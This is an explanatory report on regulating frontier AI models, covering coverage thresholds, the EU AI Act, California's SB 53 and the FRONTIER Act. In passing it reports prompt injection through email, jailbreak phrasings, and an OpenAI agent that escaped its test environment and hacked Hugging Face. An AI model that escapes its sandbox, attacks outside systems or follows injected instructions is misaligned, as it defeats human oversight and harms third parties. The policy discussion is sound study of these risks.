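# Regulating frontier AI: writing safety standards, learning from deployment, and revising the rules

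## What frontier AI regulation is and where it stands

Frontier AI regulation is the attempt to hold developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to safety requirements that a public authority sets or backs. A general-purpose model can write code, answer questions and operate software, though its developer didn't build it for any one of those jobs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and the companies that train such models are called frontier developers, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Capability is hard to write into law because nobody can measure it before the model exists, so laws usually identify frontier models by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

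A safety standard is any stated requirement for how a developer tests, secures, releases or monitors a model. The same requirement, such as testing before release whether a model can help with biological weapons, can appear in four kinds of document that differ greatly in how strongly they bind the developer.

A law binds everyone it covers, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. A code of practice spells out how to meet a law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can cite it as evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act, while one that refuses has to show compliance another way. A technical standard comes from a formal standards body, such as ISO/IEC internationally or CEN-CENELEC in Europe, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A frontier safety framework is a document that a developer writes, publishes,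 and can revise itself, stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear.

The categories overlap. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state does not choose the commitments in the framework, but a company that breaks them violates state law.

### The 2023 white paper

Most of this programme goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which explained why ordinary product rules would not fit these models and what should replace them. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager raised the conflict of interest themselves in a summary with the same title, and called readers' suspicion "healthy".

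"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mass-producing tailored disinformation, causing catastrophic harm through hacking, and evading human control. The word "could" matters because most of the proposed measures have to happen before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous, but it also makes the definition useless in court, as the paper admits. The paper suggests training computation as a first filter, with a threshold of around 10^26 operations. The main federal bill of 2026 uses the same figure.

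Three difficulties carried the argument.

Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or unscrambling words, seemed to appear suddenly. Other researchers were already disputing that interpretation in 2023. The argument is stronger for capabilities that emerge after release. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Customers can train a model further on their own data, or connect it to search engines and calculators. Years after the release of GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction. A pre-release test therefore measures only the model as it exists at the time, with the tools and techniques then known.

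Misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings that bypass the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Better refusals would not fully solve this, because the harm often depends on context the developer cannot see. For example, a company writing an internal memo and a propagandist writing a leaflet may ask for the same copywriting.

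The capabilities of frontier AI models spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost very little, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on several websites within a week. A Stanford group then spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT, though later work suggested that it fell short of the original. An open reproduction of DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 took longer, about two years.

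Anderljung and colleagues concluded from these difficulties that regulators would have to follow a model from development through release and beyond, rather than wait until it was used in a hospital or a power station. A thief can take a model before its release, and developers use models internally long before the public does. An incident in the summer of 2026, which involved no theft and no customer, also supports early oversight. An OpenAI agent escaped its isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, as the Associated Press recounted in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

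The paper's remedy had three building blocks:

- a standing process for writing safety standards and updating them, with outside experts as well as companies at the table;
- visibility for regulators, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- mechanisms to secure compliance, running from voluntary certification through fines to a government licence.

Licensing drew a lot of attention, but the paper discussed it with heavy caveats. It compared licensing with the rules for drugs and experimental aircraft, reserved it for the highest-risk activities, and said that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also warned that premature rules might become entrenched while based on poor knowledge, and that regulators without enough expertise would end up relying on the industry they oversee. People have raised both objections many times since, and most of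 them oppose regulating frontier AI at all.

### What became of the four standards

The paper also proposed four initial safety standards. Developers should assess each model's risks, testing for dangerous capabilities and controllability. They should have outside experts scrutinise the model. They should use the assessed risk to decide whether and how to release it. After deployment, they should keep monitoring it, repeating the assessment and updating the safeguards when significant new information emerges.

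The EU AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its rough equivalent of frontier models, to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks. SB 53 is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish their method for assessing catastrophic risk and to summarise the results when they release a new frontier model.

The rules on outside scrutiny are weaker. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, and a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for independent evaluation, with exceptions. Mandatory audits are among the main requirements that newer bills would add.

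Both laws require less than the paper proposes for release decisions. California's law requires developers to describe how they weigh their risk assessments before deployment, and the European law requires them to mitigate the risks they find. Neither law requires a licence, and both let the company decide what level of danger rules out a release.

The law in both Europe and California requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, which covers half of the original proposal for monitoring after deployment. The other half, revisiting the risk assessment and changing the safeguards, depends mainly on the Code in Europe and on each company's own framework in California.

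### The legal position in December 2026

| Measure | Kind | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Code of practice | Voluntary; final text of 10 July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | State law | In force since 1 January 2026; the governor signed it on 29 September 2025 |
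| New York RAISE Act | State law | Passed, not yet in effect; the governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State measure | In September 2026 OpenAI listed it with the California and New York acts, separately from a Massachusetts bill still under consideration |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | Proposed on 23 July 2026; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
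| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Presidential order | Issued; it directs federal agencies, and a president can revoke it without Congress |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | The president and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026; no legal force |

The table lists no federal statute. The binding rules for frontier developers in the United States come from the states, which can use older law as well as their new AI acts. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. According to the Associated Press, he argues that the company's practices amount to a public nuisance under state law, and he wants a judge to order changes and take away the profits. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A court has yet to decide whether public nuisance, a very old doctrine, applies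 to an escaped AI agent.

OpenAI, the company being sued, also says it wants more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Until they exist, he wants states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". Lehane is an interested party, since the details of any such law would matter a great deal to his employer. Still, industry opposition to binding rules is less uniform than it was.

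### Congress after the November elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of the 120th Congress, which sits from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll is weaker evidence of support for frontier safety law than it sounds, because the question combined AI with data centres, and the more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed the same day restricted data centres.

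President Trump is an obstacle to frontier AI regulation. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, and in February it helped stop a Republican legislator's frontier safety bill in Utah, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

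A bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin calculates in *The Congress that could decide AI* that, on current seat counts and with every Democrat in favour, passing a bill would take four Republican senators, while overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules than any now on offer, thinks that at today's level of concern the 60 votes are probably within reach but an override is not. Londono (2026) of the free-market Cato Institute also considers the veto in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, but sees it as a reason to write a bill light enough for the president to sign.

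Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed by 3 January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. The most relevant bill for frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

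That bill is already changing, and the dispute is over preemption, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The July text would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not appeared. Obernolte has not signed on, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. She would gain a bill that states can accept, but might lose the Republican votes needed to override a veto. Under her approach, courts would also have to decide which of two differently structured laws is more protective.

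Other proposals include a bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. Bernie Sanders intends to revive a bill that would ban superintelligence outright, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

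The most likely way to get provisions past a veto is to attach them to a bill the president needs, above all the annual defence bill. In early December the leading candidate was chip export controls, after a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill. Wiblin would use the same route to fund CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models (the administration has since renamed it CAISSI). Funding testers would help whoever enforces a frontier law, but it would not impose any requirements on developers.

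The next binding rule may well come from a US state or the European Union rather than from Congress. Wherever they work, its drafters will have to make the same three decisions. First, they must decide what to require and of whom, in words precise enough for an inspector to tell whether a company has complied. Second, they must decide how much a developer has to know before release, how much it may learn afterwards from real use, and whom it has to tell. Third, they must decide how to revise the rule, because the models it governs will probably change faster than a legislature can amend it.

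## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

A law that imposes safety duties must specify whom they cover. Most drafters do this with a threshold. They pick a quantity, set a value, and put heavier duties on everyone above it. For frontier AI, they can choose among four quantities: the computation used in training, the model's measured capability, the developer's revenue or spending, and the use people make of the model.

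*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests three checks on any quantity used to decide which developers or models are covered: how early anyone can know it, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can verify it. The last check draws on experience with an earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether the rules applied to them, and many of them then stayed silent.

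### Training computation

Training computation is a stand-in for what a model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act set thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 operations, above the EU threshold but below the American ones.

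The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know before a training run that the law will apply, because they budget for computation in advance. A regulator can therefore ask for a risk assessment while harm can still be prevented. Belfield adds that only a few companies can afford such runs, and only once or twice a year, so compliance costs little compared with the run. His argument assumes that more computation will remain a main source of better models, and he says the argument weakens if it doesn't.

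*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large clusters of chips that authorities can monitor, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. The first condition would fail if developers learned to spread a training run over many small clusters.

The second is already weakening. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning (further training) a smaller existing model, reusing components of earlier models, expanding an existing model, and giving the finished model far more computation when it answers. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect.

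The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closes part of this gap. Its July text adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This rule may cover more developers than the sponsors want. If a start-up spends a few thousand dollars adjusting someone else's frontier model, the resulting model's total exceeds 10^26 operations, and the text doesn't make clear whether the start-up has "trained" a frontier model.

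None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compares imposes obligations based on the computation a model uses to answer, called inference. This became a serious omission in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and that a 10^26 threshold would almost certainly have missed it.

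*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both training computation (T) and inference computation (I). The simplest version of the score is a·log(T) + b·log(I), where a and b are weights. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the computation gets the same score if it uses ten times as much to answer. This score should track capability better than training computation alone. But nobody knows before training how much inference computation users will need, so drafters who adopt the formula lose the early warning that made training computation an attractive measure.

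A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two opposite ways. Frontier runs keep growing (Belfield thought 2×10^29 operations possible by 2030), so more companies pass 10^26, and regulators have to divide their limited attention among more ordinary models. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the computation that a given capability requires. If a model with some dangerous skill took 4×10^26 operations to train in 2026, and that requirement halved every year, a model with the same skill would take only 10^26 in 2028, and a law that covers models above 10^26 would not apply to it.

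Counting the operations used to train a model also involves choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the operations used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count operations again if they are repeated after a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. Two states could write the same threshold into law but disagree about whether a model exceeds it because they answer these questions differently.

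Bommasani and colleagues conclude that computation works best as an easy first filter and should not be the only test. That seems right, because computation is a poor measure of danger but the only one of the four that a developer can estimate for a particular model before training it.

### Measured capability

A capability test covers models based on what they can do, which is usually what legislators care about. If they are worried about models helping with biological weapons, the law should cover the models that can provide that help, even those trained with little computation.

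The results of a capability test come only after training, so a rule based on them cannot easily govern how the developer trains the model. Such a rule also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because most of what the public knows about these risks still comes from developers' own investigations.

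Capability tests should age well in principle, since a dangerous skill stays dangerous when it becomes cheap. In practice the wording is difficult. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An inspector would need to know which tasks count, how many of them, and which humans to compare the system with. (How to test for a capability at all is a problem for whoever writes the requirement itself.)

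The EU AI Act supplements its 10^25 compute presumption with capability. Regulators can also consider benchmark results, parameter count, dataset size, the cost and energy use of training, and the model's market reach. A scientific panel can alert them to a model that the numerical thresholds miss. This handles unusual cases better than a single number does, but developers near the threshold are less certain whether the rules apply to them.

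### Revenue and spending

Revenue is a very poor measure of danger, and legislators use it mainly to spare small companies. Under SB 53, developers of models above 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Utah's failed HB 286 used the same computation threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, Broadband Breakfast reported.

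Accountants already produce these figures, and outsiders know how to audit them. But revenue comes after the product, sometimes long after. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two conditions for coverage under Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act: training must cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new system would have no revenue from the previous year, and the model in the Hugging Face hack had not been released when the attack began, so the bill might not cover the kind of system that prompted it.

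A spending threshold tracks risk more closely than a revenue threshold, because a company has to pay for chips and researchers before it has a model. It also covers a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing. A developer can try to evade either threshold by splitting into several companies that each fall below it. Dollar thresholds also become outdated as prices rise and the industry grows, though probably more slowly than computation thresholds do as new training methods appear.

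### The use made of the model

A use test can look at the kind of use or at its scale.

Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, took the first approach. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI systems that affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans and healthcare. Its scope was unclear. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a business that might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Colorado passed a law on automated decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter one based on notice, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

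For frontier risks, the bigger problem is that this approach puts the duty on the wrong people. If a model learns to deceive during training, a bank that later uses it is unlikely to notice. Use is also the last of the four quantities to become known. A company can avoid the rule by claiming that its software only advised and a person decided. Legislators also cannot list uses nobody has thought of yet.

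Rules can also use the number of users, which is relatively easy to count, to decide what they cover. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. User counts suit harms that spread through wide adoption, but they are nearly useless for weapons risks, where a single user may be enough to cause harm. A developer that has published its model's weights also may not know how many people use the model.

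### How the FRONTIER Act combines the tests

The FRONTIER Act covers developers based on the computation used to train their models, then uses financial figures to determine how extensive their duties are. Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers are based on financial figures for the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliated companies, and are recalculated on the first day of each month. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

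| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual outside audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

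Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company treats the money in its accounts.

Three invented developers show how the tiers work. All figures cover the same 36 months, and all three offer their models in Europe.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI development spending | FRONTIER Act | SB 53's framework duty | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
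| A | 3×10^26 | $20 million | $2 billion | Lowest tier | No | Yes |
| B | 2×10^26 | $400 million | $3 billion | Large | No | Yes |
| C | 9×10^25 | $8 billion | $12 billion | Outside | No | Yes |

A has trained the largest model and spent twice what the large tier requires, but its revenue is too low to qualify. It would have to publish a report on each new model, but would not need a framework or an audit. B would need both. California would not require a framework from B, however, because that rule applies only to companies that earned more than $500 million in a single year, and B earned $400 million over three years.

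C is the richest, with more than enough money for the very large tier, but it isn't a frontier developer because its largest run is 10% short of 10^26. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power to halt a dangerous model therefore wouldn't apply to C, since it covers only frontier developers. The official who would run the scheme could not bring C in by lowering the threshold, because the bill allows only increases.

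Whether this is a mistake depends on facts the test doesn't cover. C may have spent its $12 billion on dozens of modest models for drug discovery, in which case it should stay exempt. Or it may have deliberately kept one training run at 9×10^25 and made up the difference with distillation and inference.

A combined test exempts any developer that misses one of its conditions. Replacing "and" with "or" would bring in C, along with a number of harmless companies that spend heavily on AI. A power to designate individual developers, on the European model, would target C more precisely but give an official more discretion. The revenue condition is harder to defend because, although it protects poor companies, a company that can spend $2 billion on AI development can pay for an audit.

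### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage by company. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office before the paper appeared, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They propose covering, for example, any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The duties would apply to all of the company's risky activities, not just to particular models.

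One argument against rules that assess models one at a time is that they miss risks that don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method from a careless developer. An employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. A company might own a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has that knowledge, and the danger would come from using them together.

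Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to avoid having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them, and connect them to other software. If a disclosure duty applies to each "new" model, somebody has to decide how large a change makes a model new. The FRONTIER Act leaves that to regulations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company disclose at regular intervals what dangerous capabilities it has found in any of its systems, and disclose major decisions between those reports.

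They draw a comparison with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product such as a bank account risky overnight, so US law regulates many financial firms at the level of the firm. Regulators approve medicines product by product, and what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory doesn't usually make it more dangerous. A deployed AI system is more like a bank account, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

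This part of the case is strong, and the Hugging Face hack supports it, since the hack came out of a developer's internal evaluation. The spending trigger is less clear-cut. The sample definition of AI research covers work aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company that didn't want to be covered would soon be arguing about capability again. If the three invented developers spread their spending evenly over the years, the $1 billion trigger gives almost the reverse of the FRONTIER Act's result. C is covered at $4 billion a year, and A is not covered at about $667 million. B is not covered either, because it spends exactly $1 billion a year and the trigger requires more than that.

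Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to deal with companies that split themselves up to avoid triggering the rules, as courts and regulators already do in banking and labour law. The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule serves the same purpose, but it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary" and omits direct control, the more obvious case. A judge might well interpret the definition to include direct control, but the wording should cover it explicitly rather than rely on that.

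They also allow for hybrids, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the rules. The FRONTIER Act is already close to this, because several of its duties cover a developer's internal use of models.

### Small developers, open weights and cheaper training

The most serious objection to a company test is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show that small organisations can produce hugely influential models, and they advise against tests based on general business features such as headcount. Those tests would also cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. A test based on AI spending would exclude those companies, but it could still miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

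Evidence from recent years suggests that the computation needed to reach a given capability is falling. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, so a developer that starts from somebody else's model can avoid most of that computation. The evidence is stronger on the direction of the change than on its speed, because outsiders do not know how much computation OpenAI's models took.

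Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to run, have followed the leading models closely. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and by March 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were listing two open-weight models, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, among the frontier models. That implies a lag of about half a year, although a place on a list is a loose measure and the gap may have changed since.

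Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. But this duty falls on the original developer, and only if the model is above the 10^26 threshold. A developer that gives its models away may also resemble developer A, spending heavily but earning too little revenue to need an audit. Once the weights are public, users can retrain the model without the developer's knowledge, and the copies can't be recalled, whatever threshold the rules use.

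How much this weakens the case for regulating companies depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes mainly from the first models to have capabilities that nobody has yet studied, then a spending test covers the right few companies, and it doesn't matter much that others catch up later. If it comes from a fixed level of skill, such as enough biology to help make a weapon, then every developer that reaches that level matters, no matter how many reached it earlier. On that view, computation thresholds should cover more companies each year, although this is the usual complaint about them.

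Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough by itself if dangerous capabilities became widespread, and they say they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms made such models, a second company-based regime might cover them. For a larger number of firms, they mention restrictions on using and possessing powerful models, which they think would threaten personal liberty and might not work without intensive cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure against attack, which helps no matter who trained the model.

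## Writing a requirement that can be checked

Once a law has settled which developers it covers, it has to specify what they must do. A good requirement lets an inspector decide from its text and the company's records whether the company complied. Following it also makes the company less likely to cause a disaster. Many drafts meet only one of these criteria.

### The five parts of a requirement

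Safety standards for frontier models usually take the form "if this, then that". The "if" is a trigger, a condition indicating that a model has become dangerous enough to need more care. The "then" is an obligation. For example, if a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there, its developer must pass an outside security audit before releasing it. Unlike a coverage threshold, a trigger determines when a developer that the law already covers has to act.

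An inspector would struggle to enforce the self-copying rule because it doesn't specify what would prove that a model can't copy itself, how secure the company has to be to pass the audit, or what happens if the company releases the model anyway. A complete requirement has five parts: the trigger, the duty, the evidence that the developer met the duty, the level of risk the law accepts, and the consequence of failure.

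The FRONTIER Act, in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, has something for each part.

| Part | What the FRONTIER Act provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model capability that could pose a "catastrophic risk", judged by thresholds the developer chooses |
| Duty | Assess each model against those thresholds, mitigate the risk, and use the results in deciding on release and internal use |
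| Evidence | A published report on each new model, and a yearly outside audit of whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own framework |
| Accepted risk | Anticipated benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Consequence | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately; for imminent catastrophic risks, an order to stop |

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An official can count deaths and dollars after a disaster, but the developer has to apply the definition beforehand, when the answer depends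 on what counts as "material". Because the threshold applies to each incident separately, a model that contributed to a hundred cyberattacks costing $500 million each would not meet it, even though the damage would total $50 billion.

The consequences are weaker than the $1 million figure makes them seem. A very large developer would owe the penalty for failing to hire an assessor, refusing it access, failing to answer its report, or misrepresenting the facts. That part of the bill sets no penalty for missing the risk benchmark itself. Regulations could still require corrective action, and the Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power. But a company with inadequate safeguards might have to do little more than reply in writing if the problem was not an emergency.

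### How much risk the law accepts

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the benefits test as the benchmark for the organisations that would assess very large developers. Under the bill, a developer meets this test if the anticipated benefits of its model outweigh the model's catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

The natural reading is to compare expected values, which multiply the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. It would also pass with a 19% chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $190 billion. Few voters would probably accept a risk that high.

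The test also compares totals, so a developer can pass it without taking cheap precautions. A $50 million safeguard that cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would save $5 billion in expected losses, but the test doesn't require it because the model already passes without it. A better test would require every safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and would also cap the total risk.

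Some balancing is unavoidable, since a law that accepted no risk would ban every frontier model. The bill doesn't prescribe a formula, so one assessor could give extra weight to mass death, another could decline to, and both would be applying the law correctly. The estimate of the benefits would come largely from the developer, which has a strong incentive to inflate it, and the people who benefit may not be the people who would suffer the catastrophe.

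King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". That is a fair argument for flexibility about methods, which change quickly, but it doesn't justify being vague about how much danger the public should tolerate. Legislators can set that limit without understanding machine learning, and they have at least as strong a claim to set it as anyone else.

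### Evidence an outsider can use

A developer can run every test the law requires without giving an inspector anything to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to check different kinds of claim. If a company claims that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, a checker needs the prompts, the procedure for judging the answers, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the prompts and the instructions given to the people who rated the answers. If a company reports that outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons, a checker needs the test protocol and the amount of help that would have counted as dangerous. Companies almost never publish the protocol or explain how they chose that amount.

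In most of machine learning, researchers disclose more when a claim matters more. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the opposite happens in frontier safety, a pattern they call "evidential inversion". Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They chose this case because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk report, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but key parts of the risk report remain redacted and third parties can't reproduce the safety results.

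Developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy, because questions that test for bioweapons knowledge could help somebody build a bioweapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors would publish whatever is safe to publish and show sensitive material to confidential reviewers. If they can't show it to those reviewers, they may mention the result but can't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. A legislature could adopt the same principle and count a test result towards compliance only if someone outside the company has been able to check it.

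The FRONTIER Act would give auditors of large developers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. But the developer could restrict note-taking and copying, and could require auditors to read on its premises. Those limits protect trade secrets, but they would also make it very hard to rerun a complicated test.

### Principles and rules

A drafter also has to choose how specific to make a requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a driving example. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. For frontier AI, a principle might be that systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require tests for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Most real requirements fall between the two, and one law can contain requirements with different levels of specificity.

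| | Specific rule | Broad principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who works out what is safe | The people drafting the rule | The developer |
| Legal certainty | High | Low, with some danger of arbitrary decisions |
| Enforcement | Cheaper, since officials compare conduct with the text | Costlier, since officials judge each case |
| Ageing | Needs frequent updates when technology moves | Needs fewer |
| Fit | Often covers harmless cases or misses dangerous ones | Usually fits better |
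| New safety methods | Little reason to invent them | More reason |
| Typical failure | Box-ticking and loopholes | Bold companies do too little, nervous ones too much |

Schuett and colleagues give the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example of gaming a rule. The cars' software detected when they were being tested and reduced their emissions only during the test.

They suggest four questions for deciding how specific a requirement can be: how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which conduct would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how closely the companies' incentives match the public interest. The more confident the answers to the first two, the more specific the text can safely be. To decide which body should supply the detail, they ask who has the expertise, who can update the text easily, whose interests match the public's, and who can supervise whom.

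If companies' interests conflict with the public's, legislators shouldn't trust them to interpret a principle, but the same companies will look for loopholes in a rule. Schuett and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether this favors principles or rules, and conclude only that somebody has to watch the companies closely.

They then applied their questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023.

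| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to capabilities | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are enough |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | The science is young and companies know their own models best |
| Reporting information about models | Specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for |
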